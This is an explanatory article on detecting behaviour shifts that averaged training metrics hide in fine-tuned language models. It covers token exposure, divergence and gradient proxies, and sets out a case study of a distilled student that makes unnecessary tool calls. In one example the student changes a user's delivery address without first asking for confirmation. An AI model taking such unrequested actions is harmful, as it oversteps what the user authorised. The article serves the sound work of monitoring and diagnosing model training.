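# Detecting behaviour changes in fine-tuned models that average training metrics hide

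## Fine-tuning metrics and how an average hides a change

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model already trained on a very large body of text. Developers fine-tune models to follow instructions, call software tools, refuse dangerous requests or write in a certain manner. During a run they watch a few aggregate training metrics, chiefly the loss, each averaged over many thousands of small pieces of text. These metrics can improve from start to finish while the model begins to do one specific thing, such as refusing or flattering users, much more or much less often than before. Such a change in frequency between two versions of a model is a behaviour shift.

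### Tokens, checkpoints and four kinds of training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how it writes. The model takes the prompt and the reply so far and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the reply and runs the model again, until it draws an end token or the reply reaches a length limit. This process is called free generation, and it is how a model works in use.

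The model's weights, often billions of numbers, determine those probabilities, and training changes the weights in small steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment, so anyone with the files can run two checkpoints side by side as separate models. The reference model is the checkpoint used for comparison, usually the model before fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example replies from people or other models, raising the probability of those replies token by token. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) explain in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the prompt acts as a fixed prefix and only the reply counts towards the loss.

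Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between replies. In direct preference optimisation, a widely used variant, each example contains a prompt, an accepted reply and a rejected one (*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, 2026). Training makes the accepted reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) write in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that the penalty keeps the model fluent and stops it from over-optimising the reward.

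Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities. The training text can be a fixed set of replies that the teacher generated. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token.

Verma (2026) writes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a checkable reward teaches judgment.

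### The loss as a mean

At a single position the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token in the data. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token that the model expected with probability 1 costs nothing, one at 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, and one at 0.01 costs 4.6. The loss on the dashboard is a mean of these costs:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sum_i m_i}\sum_i m_i\,\bigl[-\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})\bigr]$$

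Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_i$ for the token at position $i$ and $x_{<i}$ for the tokens before it. The loss mask $m_i$ is 1 if token $i$ counts towards the loss and 0 if it does not. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, write the loss in this form and note that supervised fine-tuning sets the mask to 0 on the prompt and to 1 on every token of the reply. They consider it a mistake to count every reply token, because common words and stock phrases then outweigh the few tokens that matter for the task.

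A masked token adds nothing to the loss or to the gradient, the vector the optimiser uses to update the weights. If a formatting error masks the opening token of every tool call, the model gets no direct training at the point where a call begins, but the loss curve still looks normal. Verma's book has a chapter on a masking bug that "silently kills" supervised fine-tuning.

A second choice is that $x_{<i}$ always contains the tokens from the data, even where the model would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing, and it makes training fast because one pass through the model scores every position of a reply at once. It also means that the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. If the model would have opened with a tool call where the data have a plain answer, the loss is high on the first token, but the later tokens are still scored as continuations of the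 plain answer. In free generation, the model would have continued from the tool call instead, and the reply would have differed from the first token on.

Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias (unrelated to token exposure, which is a count of training tokens). *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to distillation on fixed teacher text, and *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) says that training on the student's own text reduces it. Measurements can also use either fixed text or the model's own text. *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tracks the student's uncertainty both on a frozen set of prefixes and on text newly generated by each checkpoint. The frozen set allows checkpoints to be compared on the same text, but only the new text reflects changes in the situations that the model's own output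 creates.

"The mean" is ambiguous because it can be taken over all tokens in a batch, which gives long replies more weight, or within each reply first and then across replies. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, originally divided by the length of each reply, which Yang and colleagues say biased its updates towards short replies. They average over all tokens in the batch instead. With either method, a single token in a long reply has little weight in the mean.

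### A 200-token reply with one decision

For example, an assistant with a search tool might write 200-token replies. The first token is a decision token because it determines whether the reply is a tool call or a plain answer. For a certain kind of prompt, 10% of the replies in the training data are tool calls, but the fine-tuned model now makes a call in 40% of its replies. For simplicity, this example assumes that calls and answers are equally long and that the model fits the other 199 tokens exactly as well as before.

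The expected loss at the decision token is $-(0.1\ln 0.4+0.9\ln 0.6)=0.551$ nats. A model that matched the data would not score zero there, because the data themselves vary; it would score $-(0.1\ln 0.1+0.9\ln 0.9)=0.325$. The excess is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}=-0.139+0.365=0.226\ \text{nats.}$$

Divided by 200 tokens, that comes to 0.0011.

| | Model matches the data | Model after the shift |
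|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per 100 replies | 10 | 40 |
| Expected loss at the decision token (nats) | 0.325 | 0.551 |
| Its contribution to the mean loss (nats per token) | 0.0016 | 0.0028 |

If the training loss is about 1 nat per token, the quadrupling of tool calls raises it by about 0.1%, which the usual variation between batches would easily hide. If the other 199 tokens also improve by 0.01 nats each because the model has learned the house style, the mean loss shows a net fall of 0.0088 nats while the tool calls increase.

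Mean token accuracy, the share of positions where the model's most probable token is correct, hides the shift even more. The plain answer is still the most probable opening at 60%, so accuracy at the decision token stays at 90%. If every prompt had these odds, a test with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would find no tool calls from either model. Counting the calls in 100 sampled replies would reveal the change, with around 40 calls (standard error about 5) instead of around 10.

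Averages also hide changes in ordinary training. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that models make many abrupt improvements that a single loss curve for all the data hides, because sharp drops at different times add up to a smooth curve. They trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by their individual loss curves, which revealed groups based on digit position. They could detect the skill of carrying a digit only after they also split each change in loss by direction in weight space. Their evidence concerns skills that models gain, rather than lost refusals or new habits of flattery, but averaging can hide those changes in the same way.

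### Token exposure

The cheapest thing to measure is what the model trained on. For a category $c$ of tokens (from one source, say, or belonging to one behaviour), token exposure is a count and a share:

$$N_c=\sum_i m_i\,\mathbf{1}[i\in c],\qquad s_c=\frac{N_c}{\sum_i m_i}$$

The formula should include the mask, because training doesn't directly teach the model to produce tokens that carry no loss. The measured share of tool use also depends heavily on which category of tokens is counted. In 10,000 replies like the one above, there are 2 million loss-bearing tokens. Replies that call a tool account for 10% of them, while the tokens that open a call account for 0.05%. Both figures correctly describe how much tool use the data contain, but they differ by a factor of 200.

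A group's share of replies can also differ from its share of tokens. *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a distillation run in which 36% of the student's replies were correct, but those replies contained only 26% of the tokens because the wrong replies were 1.6 times as long. A developer who balanced correct and wrong replies by count in that run would have trained on more wrong text than intended.

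A token count doesn't reflect what the tokens mean, so a thousand tokens of refusal and a thousand tokens of compliance count as equal exposure even though they have opposite effects. It also doesn't reflect what the model has already learned. A boilerplate sentence adds to the total every time it occurs, long after the model has learned to predict it with near certainty. Low exposure therefore doesn't prove that an effect is small, although Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that cross-entropy on small datasets leads models to learn dominant patterns at the expense of rare ones.

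### Divergence between two models

Another way is to ignore the training data and compare the models themselves. The per-token divergence at position $t$ is the distance between their next-token distributions after the same prefix. With the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence it is

$$D_t(y_{<t})=\sum_{v}p_{\text{new}}(v\mid y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(v\mid y_{<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(v\mid y_{<t})}$$

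where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and "old" is the reference model. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, a common alternative, takes the midpoint of the two distributions and averages the KL divergence of each from it, which makes the result symmetric and keeps it finite.

The move from tokens to whole replies rests on the chain rule. A model's probability for a reply is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for that reply is a sum of one term per token. Average that sum over replies that the new model writes, and each term becomes the KL divergence at its position. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the result:

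$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,p_{\text{old}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{new}}}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_t(y_{<t})\Bigr]$$

This is the sequence-level divergence. In the worked example, suppose the old model calls the tool 10% of the time and the new one 40%, and they agree on everything after the opening token. That token contributes $0.4\ln 4+0.6\ln(0.6/0.9)=0.311$ nats and the others contribute nothing, so the total for the reply is 0.311 nats, or a mean of 0.0016 per token. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 0.226 nats, which equals the excess loss because the old model matches the data in this example.

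The sum avoids the division by 200, but it grows with length. A faint change of style worth 0.002 nats per token adds 0.398 nats over the remaining 199 tokens, more than the quadrupling of tool calls does. Measuring the divergence at each position distinguishes the two, because the decision token appears as a single spike about 150 times as high as its neighbours.

Nobody can compute the sequence-level divergence exactly, because it is a sum over every possible reply. Amini and colleagues describe the usual workaround: sample replies from the new model and average the log ratio. This estimate is right on average but noisy. In the example, each reply with a call gives 1.386 and each plain answer gives −0.405, so six samples in ten are negative, although the true divergence can't be. Their estimator samples replies in the same way but computes the exact divergence over the vocabulary at each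 position, and they prove that its variance is never higher than that of the usual estimate. In the example, it would give 0.311 for every reply.

The expectation in the formula is over the new model's own text. If the sum is measured on the training data instead, under teacher forcing, it gives too little weight to situations that the new model now enters often but the data rarely contain. Tang and Munos identify a related gap in training code. Many implementations of the KL penalty differentiate each per-token term separately, which omits a token's effect on the divergence of later tokens, so the optimiser receives a partial gradient at best. For a decision token, the omitted part could well be larger than the part the optimiser receives.

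A high loss is only a weak sign of a decision token. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) plots the loss at high-loss tokens against how far the text just after them diverged. The trend was positive but very scattered. Many tokens with a high loss were followed by little divergence, and some with a moderate loss changed the direction of the reply.

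A divergence also doesn't show which behaviour changed. A rise in probability from 10% to 40% at one token produces 0.311 nats whether the behaviour is a search query, a refusal or an insult.

### Gradient proxies

Training changes a model's weights through gradients, so a third approach measures the size and direction of each token's contribution to the gradient. The full gradient has one entry per weight, so storing it for every example takes a lot of space. A gradient proxy is a substitute that needs fewer resources.

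The simplest one comes from the last layer. The model outputs a score $z_k$, a logit, for each token $k$, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities, $p_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. For a target token $y$ the loss is therefore $-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiate with respect to $z_k$ and the result is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y]$$

that is, the predicted distribution minus a target distribution with all its mass on $y$. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) runs this backwards: subtract the logit gradient of any token-level loss from the model's prediction and what remains is the target towards which that loss drives the model.

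The gradient at the target has size $1-p_y$, which is the proxy. Yang and colleagues provide some support for it in reinforcement learning. They prove that if no layer stretches or shrinks signals beyond fixed limits, the size of the gradient that one token sends back to any layer lies between two multiples of $1-p_y$ times the token's weight in the objective. In their experiments on logic puzzles with a 7-billion-parameter model, updating on only the improbable tokens changed the probabilities of the confident tokens more than updating on the confident tokens themselves did.

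In the worked example, the proxy averages 0.42 at the decision token, against 0.01 at an ordinary token that the model predicts with 99% confidence. By this measure, the decision token contributes about as much gradient as 42 ordinary tokens, though it barely affects the mean loss. But the proxy measures surprise, so it still averages 0.18 for a model that calls the tool exactly as often as the data do, even though that model's expected gradient is zero. The signed gradient is more informative. On the logit for a tool call it is $0.4-0.1=0.3$, so gradient descent pushes the call rate back down. Supervised training on these data alone would therefore eventually repair the shift. The shift lasts only if other data or a reward pushes the other way, the mask excludes the position from the loss, or the run ends too soon.

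Some proxies are less directly related to the weights. In *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) distilled two teachers into one student. They average the squared per-token divergence and warn that this is not the norm of a parameter gradient.

To link a particular behaviour to particular data one needs direction as well as size. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be a number that measures the behaviour, for instance the log-probability of opening with a tool call. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L$. To first order, then,

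$$\Delta\phi\approx-\eta\,\nabla\phi\cdot\nabla L$$

The behaviour becomes more frequent when the dot product is negative, becomes less frequent when it is positive, and does not change when the two gradients are at right angles. Since $\nabla L$ is an average over examples, the estimate splits into one term per example, and these terms can be used to identify examples that may have caused the change. *Concept Influence* (2026) gives the general form, in which $\phi$ can be any differentiable function of the weights.

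*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) applies the same reasoning to how training on one example changes the model's answers to other prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on needless refusals, writes this change as a product of three factors: the logit gradient on the training example, a matrix measuring how strongly the two prompts depend on the same weights, and a conversion from logits to log-probabilities. The paper applies the formula to the first token of the reply, where the formula requires no further assumptions about the rest of the sequence.

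*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the move from influence functions, which correct for the curvature of the loss but are impractical for large models, to TracIn, which omits that correction. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes TracIn as a sum of dot products over several checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate, and LESS as a variant that uses cosines so that gradient norm alone does not favour long answers. Both methods compute an example's gradient from its mean loss over the answer, so they have the same averaging problem as the training metrics, and the decision token is only one of 200 contributors in a 200-token answer. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) works at a finer level, taking the cosine between the distillation gradient and the update that would most improve the student's chance of success. By this measure, the teacher's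 guidance was more useful on replies that the student was getting wrong.

These estimates are all local. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) justifies the first-order term for a single step or a short stretch at a small learning rate, but over a whole run the error can be large. For example, for the tool-call rate to go from 10% to 40%, the logit of a call has to rise by 1.79 relative to that of a plain answer. The slope of the call rate with respect to this logit difference is initially $0.1\times 0.9=0.09$, so a straight line from the first checkpoint predicts a call rate of 26% rather than 40%.

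A high attribution score may mean only that the training step was large. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small model during reinforcement learning and tested whether attribution methods could find the training steps responsible. Ranking steps by gradient size alone, without specifying a behaviour, did more than four times better than chance. On two of three random seeds, it matched or beat the best method that targeted the behaviour.

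### Whether something changed, and where it came from

Detecting a behaviour change requires two checkpoints and a set of prompts. One can count how often a behaviour appears in sampled replies or measure the divergence between the models, without access to the training data. Tracing the change to its source requires the data, the rewards or the teacher, and exposure and gradient proxies help with this step. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* starts from a prompt to which the two checkpoints respond differently, then looks for the training examples that contributed to the difference.

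It is hard to attribute a behaviour change to its cause before detecting the change. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) criticises standard attribution for requiring the user to name the behaviour in advance, and few people would have thought to name mentions of goblins before they became frequent in ChatGPT's responses. A detected change remains a valid finding even if nobody identifies its cause. Exposure and gradients can only suggest possible causes, because a source may be common in the training data, or align well with the behaviour, and still have no effect on the final model. Confirming that a source had an effect requires retraining with it removed or altered and counting the behaviour again.

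## Two teachers and a student that calls tools too often

A real training run produced a milder version of the problem in the worked example above, where a hypothetical assistant quadrupled its tool calls while its mean loss barely moved. In *Behavior Leverage Imbalance in Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Chen and Mao (2026) trained one student model with two teachers, one specialised in tool calls and one in direct answers. The student became more reliable at calling a tool when a request needed one, but it also made unnecessary calls about twice as often as before.

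The authors posted the paper in July 2026 and have since revised it under two new titles, *Diagnosing and Calibrating Tool-Call Boundary Drift in Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* and *When Top-K Misses the Decision*. At first they blamed the student's excess tool calls on strong learning signals at a few influential tokens, but they now put much of the blame on a shortcut in the loss that discards one teacher's corrections. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from the latest version.

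### How on-policy distillation works

On-policy distillation repeats four steps:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a reply by free generation.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the student's reply and gives its own next-token distribution at every position, without writing anything itself.
3. The training code measures the divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions at each position and averages the results.
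4. The optimiser changes the student's weights to reduce that average, and the updated student writes the next replies.

The student gets a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives it one score for a whole reply. The method therefore needs little compute. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the recipe behind the Qwen3 models with a fraction of the compute that reinforcement learning uses.

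Developers use multiple teachers to combine several skills in one model. *MOPD*, for example, first trains a separate teacher for each field with reinforcement learning, then uses all of them to supervise the student's own replies. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* distinguishes routing, which assigns each reply to one teacher, from aggregation, which combines several teachers' supervision of the same reply. Shen and colleagues use routing. A label on each training example determines which teacher supervises it, and the student never sees the label.

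Their loss is a form of generalised knowledge distillation. Let $p_i$ be the teacher's distribution at position $i$, $q_i$ the student's, and $S_i$ the 32 tokens that the teacher considers most probable there. The code discards every other token, rescales both distributions so that they sum to one, and takes the JS divergence:

$$d_i=\mathrm{JSD}(\tilde p_i\,\|\,\tilde q_i),\qquad \tilde p_i(v)=\frac{p_i(v)}{\sum_{u\in S_i}p_i(u)},\quad \tilde q_i(v)=\frac{q_i(v)}{\sum_{u\in S_i}q_i(u)}$$

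The loss for a reply of $T$ tokens is then

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}d_i+0.3\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{reply from the dataset}]\cdot\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}$$

Keeping only 32 tokens per position greatly reduces data transfer. The student generates 80% of the replies, and the rest come from the dataset. The second term is the ordinary supervised loss on the dataset replies, which keeps the student's tool calls in the right format.

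### The training run and the shift

The student was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. Both teachers started from the same checkpoint, and each received supervised fine-tuning on one kind of reply. The data came from APIGen-MT, a collection of simulated conversations between users and an assistant with tools. The training set had 15,419 examples that end in a tool call and 15,245 that end in a direct answer. Shen and colleagues trained the student for 319 steps with each of three random seeds. They tested it on 4,000 decisions from held-out conversations, and half of those decisions required a tool call.

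| | Correct decisions | Calls when it should answer | Calls when it should call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.7% | 7.2% | 68.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on both kinds of reply | 85.3% | 4.9% | 75.5% |
| Two-teacher distillation | 88.6% | 14.2% | 91.5% |

The share of correct decisions looked healthy. The two-teacher student scores highest of the three models because the test is balanced and its 23-point gain on requests that needed a call outweighs its 7-point loss on requests that didn't. The student became more likely to call tools on both kinds of request, but it also got better at distinguishing them, since its call rate rose by 1.6 in log-odds when a call was needed and by 0.8 when it wasn't.

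The unnecessary calls could do some harm. One test user wanted to change a suite number in a delivery address. The right response was to summarise the change and ask for confirmation, but the student called the address tool immediately. In longer simulated dialogues, it made three or more calls in a row on 15.1% of user turns, compared with 5.1% for the model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It also became worse at recognising requests it couldn't fulfil, with its accuracy on them falling from 68.1% to 51.2% on a multiple-choice test called When2Call.

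### What the averages showed

As evidence about the training metrics, the paper compares how much signal each teacher supplied. It prints no loss curve. Every ten steps of a representative run, the authors saved one tool-call example and one direct-answer example, which gave them 31 pairs. They divided the amount of signal for tool calls by the amount for direct answers.

| Diagnostic | Definition, for each kind of example | Ratio | 95% interval |
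|---|---|---|---|
| Token exposure | $N$, the number of loss-bearing tokens | 0.81 | 0.65 to 1.01 |
| Per-token divergence | $\sum d_i/N$ | 1.03 | 0.73 to 1.43 |
| Squared-divergence proxy | $\sum d_i^2/N$ | 1.34 | 0.81 to 2.17 |

Squaring gives large divergences more weight, and in the first version Shen and colleagues called this quantity a gradient proxy. All three intervals include 1, so none of the diagnostics showed that either teacher dominated. But with only 31 pairs, the results are also compatible with 40% more divergence per token on the tool-call side, or with twice as much squared divergence, so they don't show that the teachers were balanced. Shen and colleagues originally said that direct answers received more exposure and more divergence in several runs, but now say only that the data show no stable direction.

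In the second version, Shen and colleagues also checked whether the tool-call teacher dominated because it was more certain. Its distributions had lower entropy (about 0.08, compared with 0.10 for the other teacher), but this did not produce a larger average divergence.

On average, 1% of the tokens in a reply accounted for 41% of its divergence, and 5% accounted for 77%. Shen and colleagues had the three trained students write 3,000 new replies and grouped these by whether the student had chosen the same kind of reply as its teacher would. When the student answered directly but the tool-call teacher would have made a call, the divergence per token was 55 times as high as when they agreed. When the student made an unnecessary call under the direct-answer teacher, it was only twice as high. Only 80 wrong direct answers accounted for more than half of the squared-divergence proxy across all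 3,000 replies.

Those 80 requests might simply have been hard. A further test used two copies of each of 400 requests, forcing the student to begin with a call in one and an answer in the other. The wrong opening still raised the divergence per token by a factor of 27 under the tool-call teacher, compared with 2.7 under the direct-answer teacher. The loss was therefore much more sensitive to a missing call than to an unnecessary one, a difference hidden by the ratio of 1.03 between the averages.

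### An example with equal averages and unequal pull

The original explanation was an imbalance in behaviour leverage, which Shen and colleagues define as how much a token position controls what kind of reply follows. A decision token, such as the marker that opens a tool call, has high leverage, whereas most words in a direct answer affect only a phrase. They argued that the tool-call teacher's signal was concentrated on high-leverage tokens, while the direct-answer teacher's was spread over ordinary words.

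An example with invented numbers shows how this could unbalance a student. Both teachers are certain about the first token, but one always opens with a tool call and the other never does. Before training, the student opens with a call 50% of the time when the request needs one and 3% of the time when it doesn't.

| Invented numbers | Tool-call teacher | Direct-answer teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Reply length (tokens) | 40 | 200 |
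| Mean per-token divergence (nats) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Divergence at the first token | 0.216 | 0.011 |
| Mean divergence at the other tokens | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Push on the logit of a call | +0.137 | −0.010 |
| The same push divided by reply length | +0.0034 | −0.00005 |

The push is the rate at which gradient descent on the JS divergence would change the logit. If $s$ is the probability that the student gives to the correct kind of opening, its size is

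$$\tfrac12\,s(1-s)\ln\frac{1+s}{s}$$

A dashboard would show equal divergence for the two teachers, and the direct-answer teacher supplies five times as many tokens. But at the first token, the tool-call teacher pushes the student 13 times as hard. If the code divides each reply's loss by its length, that factor grows to 67.

Suppose that training can only raise or lower the logit of a call by the same amount on every request. The logit rises until the two pushes cancel. The student then calls a tool on 94% of the requests that need one and on 33% of those that don't. Its share of correct decisions on a balanced test rises from 73.5% to 80.5%, but unnecessary calls increase elevenfold. If the code instead averages over all tokens in the batch, reply length no longer matters and the pushes cancel at 85% and 15%. A real student also learns to distinguish the two kinds of request, which reduces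 both missed and unnecessary calls.

### The correction that the loss left out

Shen and colleagues tested whether the first few tokens caused the problem by weakening the signal there. They used their Soft Clamp method, which caps any per-token divergence greater than three times the batch mean. Applied to whole replies in one run, it cut unnecessary calls from 13.65% to 9.0%. When they applied it only to the first four tokens, the rate was 13.75%. Only about 2% of the tokens that the full method capped were among the first four. They concluded that later tokens could have leverage too, which kept their explanation viable but made it less specific.

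Another of their diagnostics, signed pressure, suggests a better one. It is the teacher's probability for a call at the first position minus the student's:

$$P_{\text{signed}}=p_1(\text{call})-q_1(\text{call})$$

A negative value means that the teacher gives a tool call a lower probability than the student does. On requests that should get a direct answer, the direct-answer teacher assigned a probability of about 0.00000006 to a call. The trained students assigned about 0.16 on average, so the signed pressure was about −0.16. The teacher and students still differed strongly after 319 steps of training.

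The reason was the restriction to 32 tokens. The direct-answer teacher gives the call marker such a low probability that it typically ranks around 236th in the vocabulary. Shen and colleagues checked 500 requests and found the marker among the teacher's top 32 tokens in only 0.4% of them, even though those 32 tokens held 99.99% of the teacher's probability. When the marker is not in the top 32, the code also removes it from the student's distribution.

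Suppose the student gives a tool call a probability of 70% and divides the other 30% among possible answers exactly as the teacher would. Over the full vocabulary, the JS divergence is 0.34 nats, about half of the maximum. After truncation and rescaling, the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is zero and the student receives no correction. Breaking the logged divergence down more finely would not reveal this error, because the logged values don't include it.

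On requests that need a tool, the tool-call teacher always ranks the marker first, so its signal survives. The authors measured the push on the logit of a call with and without truncation, using the trained students:

| | Marker among the top 32 | Push with 32 tokens | Push with full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that need a direct answer | 0.4% | −0.000002 | −0.041 |
| Requests that need a tool call | 100% | +0.0012 | +0.020 |

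With the full vocabulary, the direct-answer teacher would push these students away from tool calls twice as strongly as the tool-call teacher pushes them towards calls. With a list of only 32 tokens, almost nothing pushes them away. Lengthening the list is an inefficient solution, since even a list of 256 tokens omits the marker on 48% of the direct-answer requests.

### Retraining with the marker restored

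These measurements come from students that had already drifted, and they cover a single position. Shen and colleagues tested whether the omission affects behaviour by retraining the student with the direct-answer teacher's exact value for the marker added back, first at the opening position only and then at every position. They also ran two controls. One added an unrelated token with about the same low probability under the teacher as the marker. The other applied a logit gradient of the same size as the marker's to an unrelated token.

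| Training, three seeds each | First token is a wrong call | Unnecessary calls in full replies | Calls when it should call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 14.5% | 14.2% | 91.5% |
| Marker restored at the first position | 3.4% | 13.5% | 91.5% |
| Marker restored at every position | 3.6% | 3.7% | 79.1% |
| Unrelated token added | 13.4% | 13.3% | 90.4% |
| Gradient applied to an unrelated token | 9.3% | 11.7% | 86.9% |

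Restoring the marker at the first position changed the first token but not the outcome. The students learned to write a few words before making the unnecessary call, and these delayed calls rose from 0.8% to 10.4% of the replies that should have been direct answers. A developer who monitored only the first token would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved. Free generation revealed the delayed calls because it counts a call anywhere in the reply.

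Restoring the marker everywhere removed about three quarters of the unnecessary calls. Neither control removed nearly as many, so neither a longer token list nor a gradient of the right size explains the result. The second control is the weaker one because it matched the gradient only at the output, so the effect on the layers below could still differ, and because it damaged the students in other ways. Their mean When2Call score fell from 66% to 27%, with very large differences between seeds.

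### Remedies and what they cost

Restoring the marker everywhere was a diagnostic, and the authors don't recommend it, because the student also missed many more of the calls that it should have made. They compared four less drastic changes to training:

- Hard Clip cuts off every per-token divergence at a fixed value of 0.5, and tokens above it no longer contribute a gradient.
- Global Reweight gives tokens with a high divergence less weight relative to the rest of the batch.
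- Soft Clamp, described above, still passes on a reduced gradient from the tokens that it caps.
- The support union adds the student's own top 32 tokens to the teacher's, so that any token the student overrates is likely to be included.

| | Unnecessary calls | Calls when it should call | Tool calls per user turn | Whole dialogues correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 14.2% | 91.5% | 1.52 | 7.0% |
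| Hard Clip | 11.9% | 89.2% | 1.35 | 6.0% |
| Global Reweight | 9.7% | 86.9% | 1.30 | 5.3% |
| Soft Clamp | 9.0% | 86.5% | 1.29 | 6.2% |
| Support union | 7.4% | 87.0% | 1.12 | 4.1% |
| Marker restored at every position | 3.7% | 79.1% | 0.98 | 3.4% |

The support union looks best on single decisions, and it is the only one of the four methods that addresses the omission directly. The two lists overlap so much that it needs only 39 tokens per position on average, although each training step takes 16% longer. Soft Clamp mostly makes the student less likely to call tools in general. Lowering the logit of a call while the original student generates text reduced wrong first tokens by nearly the same amount without retraining, but lost slightly more of the necessary calls.

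The last column counts against all of these methods. The student that calls tools too often completes the most dialogues correctly, because a dialogue fails if a single necessary call is missing. Every model scores low, and the test ignores the quality of the final answer, so this doesn't show that over-calling is harmless. But a developer has to decide which error is worse. In the authors' calculation, the original loss has the lowest expected penalty if a missed call is at least twice as bad as an unnecessary one, and the support union has the lowest if the two are equally bad or unnecessary calls are worse.

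### How far the causal claim reaches

The experiments did not vary exposure, divergence and gradient size independently. Exposure is the least tested, because every run used the same roughly equal numbers of tool-call and direct-answer examples, so the effect of doubling the direct answers is unknown. The capping and reweighting methods do vary divergence size, and all of them reduced unnecessary calls, but they act on both teachers at once. Gradient size is the only factor with a matched control. The case for the missing marker is much stronger than that for leverage, although Shen and colleagues claim only that the omission is one contributing cause. They did not train a student on the full vocabulary, which would have been the most direct test.

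The full set of experiments covers one model, one pair of teachers and three seeds. A smaller student, Qwen3.5-4B, also made unnecessary tool calls more often after two-teacher distillation (12.8%) than after supervised fine-tuning (7.5%). The marker experiments were not repeated on it.

They repeated part of the work on Llama-3.1-8B, an older Meta model that writes its tool calls in a different format. The direct-answer teacher's top 32 tokens omitted the opening token of a call on all 500 requests. Two-teacher distillation led to unnecessary calls on 28.8% of direct-answer requests, and the support union reduced this to 11.1%. However, Llama had made unnecessary calls on 59.7% of these requests before any training. Distillation therefore roughly halved the rate, and the result looks like a drift towards tools only when compared with supervised fine-tuning, at 10.3%. The Llama runs support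 the claim that truncation removes a useful correction, but they don't reproduce the behaviour shift seen in Qwen.

Other work shows that the conditions behind this problem are common. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026), published a few months earlier, recommends computing the loss only on the teacher's top tokens and reports more stable training and better results, including on a mix of agent tasks and mathematics. It also masks special tokens. If the mask covers the call marker, which is a special token in Qwen models, the student gets no correction there from either teacher. *Open-MOPD* (2026) addresses imbalance between three teachers, for mathematics, code and instruction-following. Replies can run to about 16,000 tokens in mathematics and code but only 2,000 in instruction-following, and the method sets a target share of one third for each teacher. Equal shares would not have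 helped the Qwen student, because its direct-answer teacher already supplied about as much signal as the other teacher, but almost none on the token that opens a call.

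## Falling loss and wrong output: single tokens that decide the answer

Supervised fine-tuning without a teacher can also go wrong at a single token while the loss falls. The loss may leave out that token, or give it too little weight for the error to be noticeable. Training may also make the right token more likely without making it the most likely. In preference training, the loss can fall even as the preferred answer becomes less probable.

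### A reply with no trained ending

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software. Among other faults, the system found that the loss mask for GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, excluded the end token, which closes a reply. The model trained on the rest of each reply but never on stopping, and the loss fell as usual.

Suppose replies have 200 tokens plus an end token, which the model initially predicts with probability 0.99. Training on the other tokens changes weights that the end token also depends on, and its probability drifts down to 0.6. Four in ten replies now run past the point where they should stop. Because the faulty mask leaves the end token out of the loss, the drift doesn't raise the mean loss and training doesn't correct it. With a correct mask, the mean loss would rise by 0.0025 nats, and the end token's gradient would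 push its probability back up.

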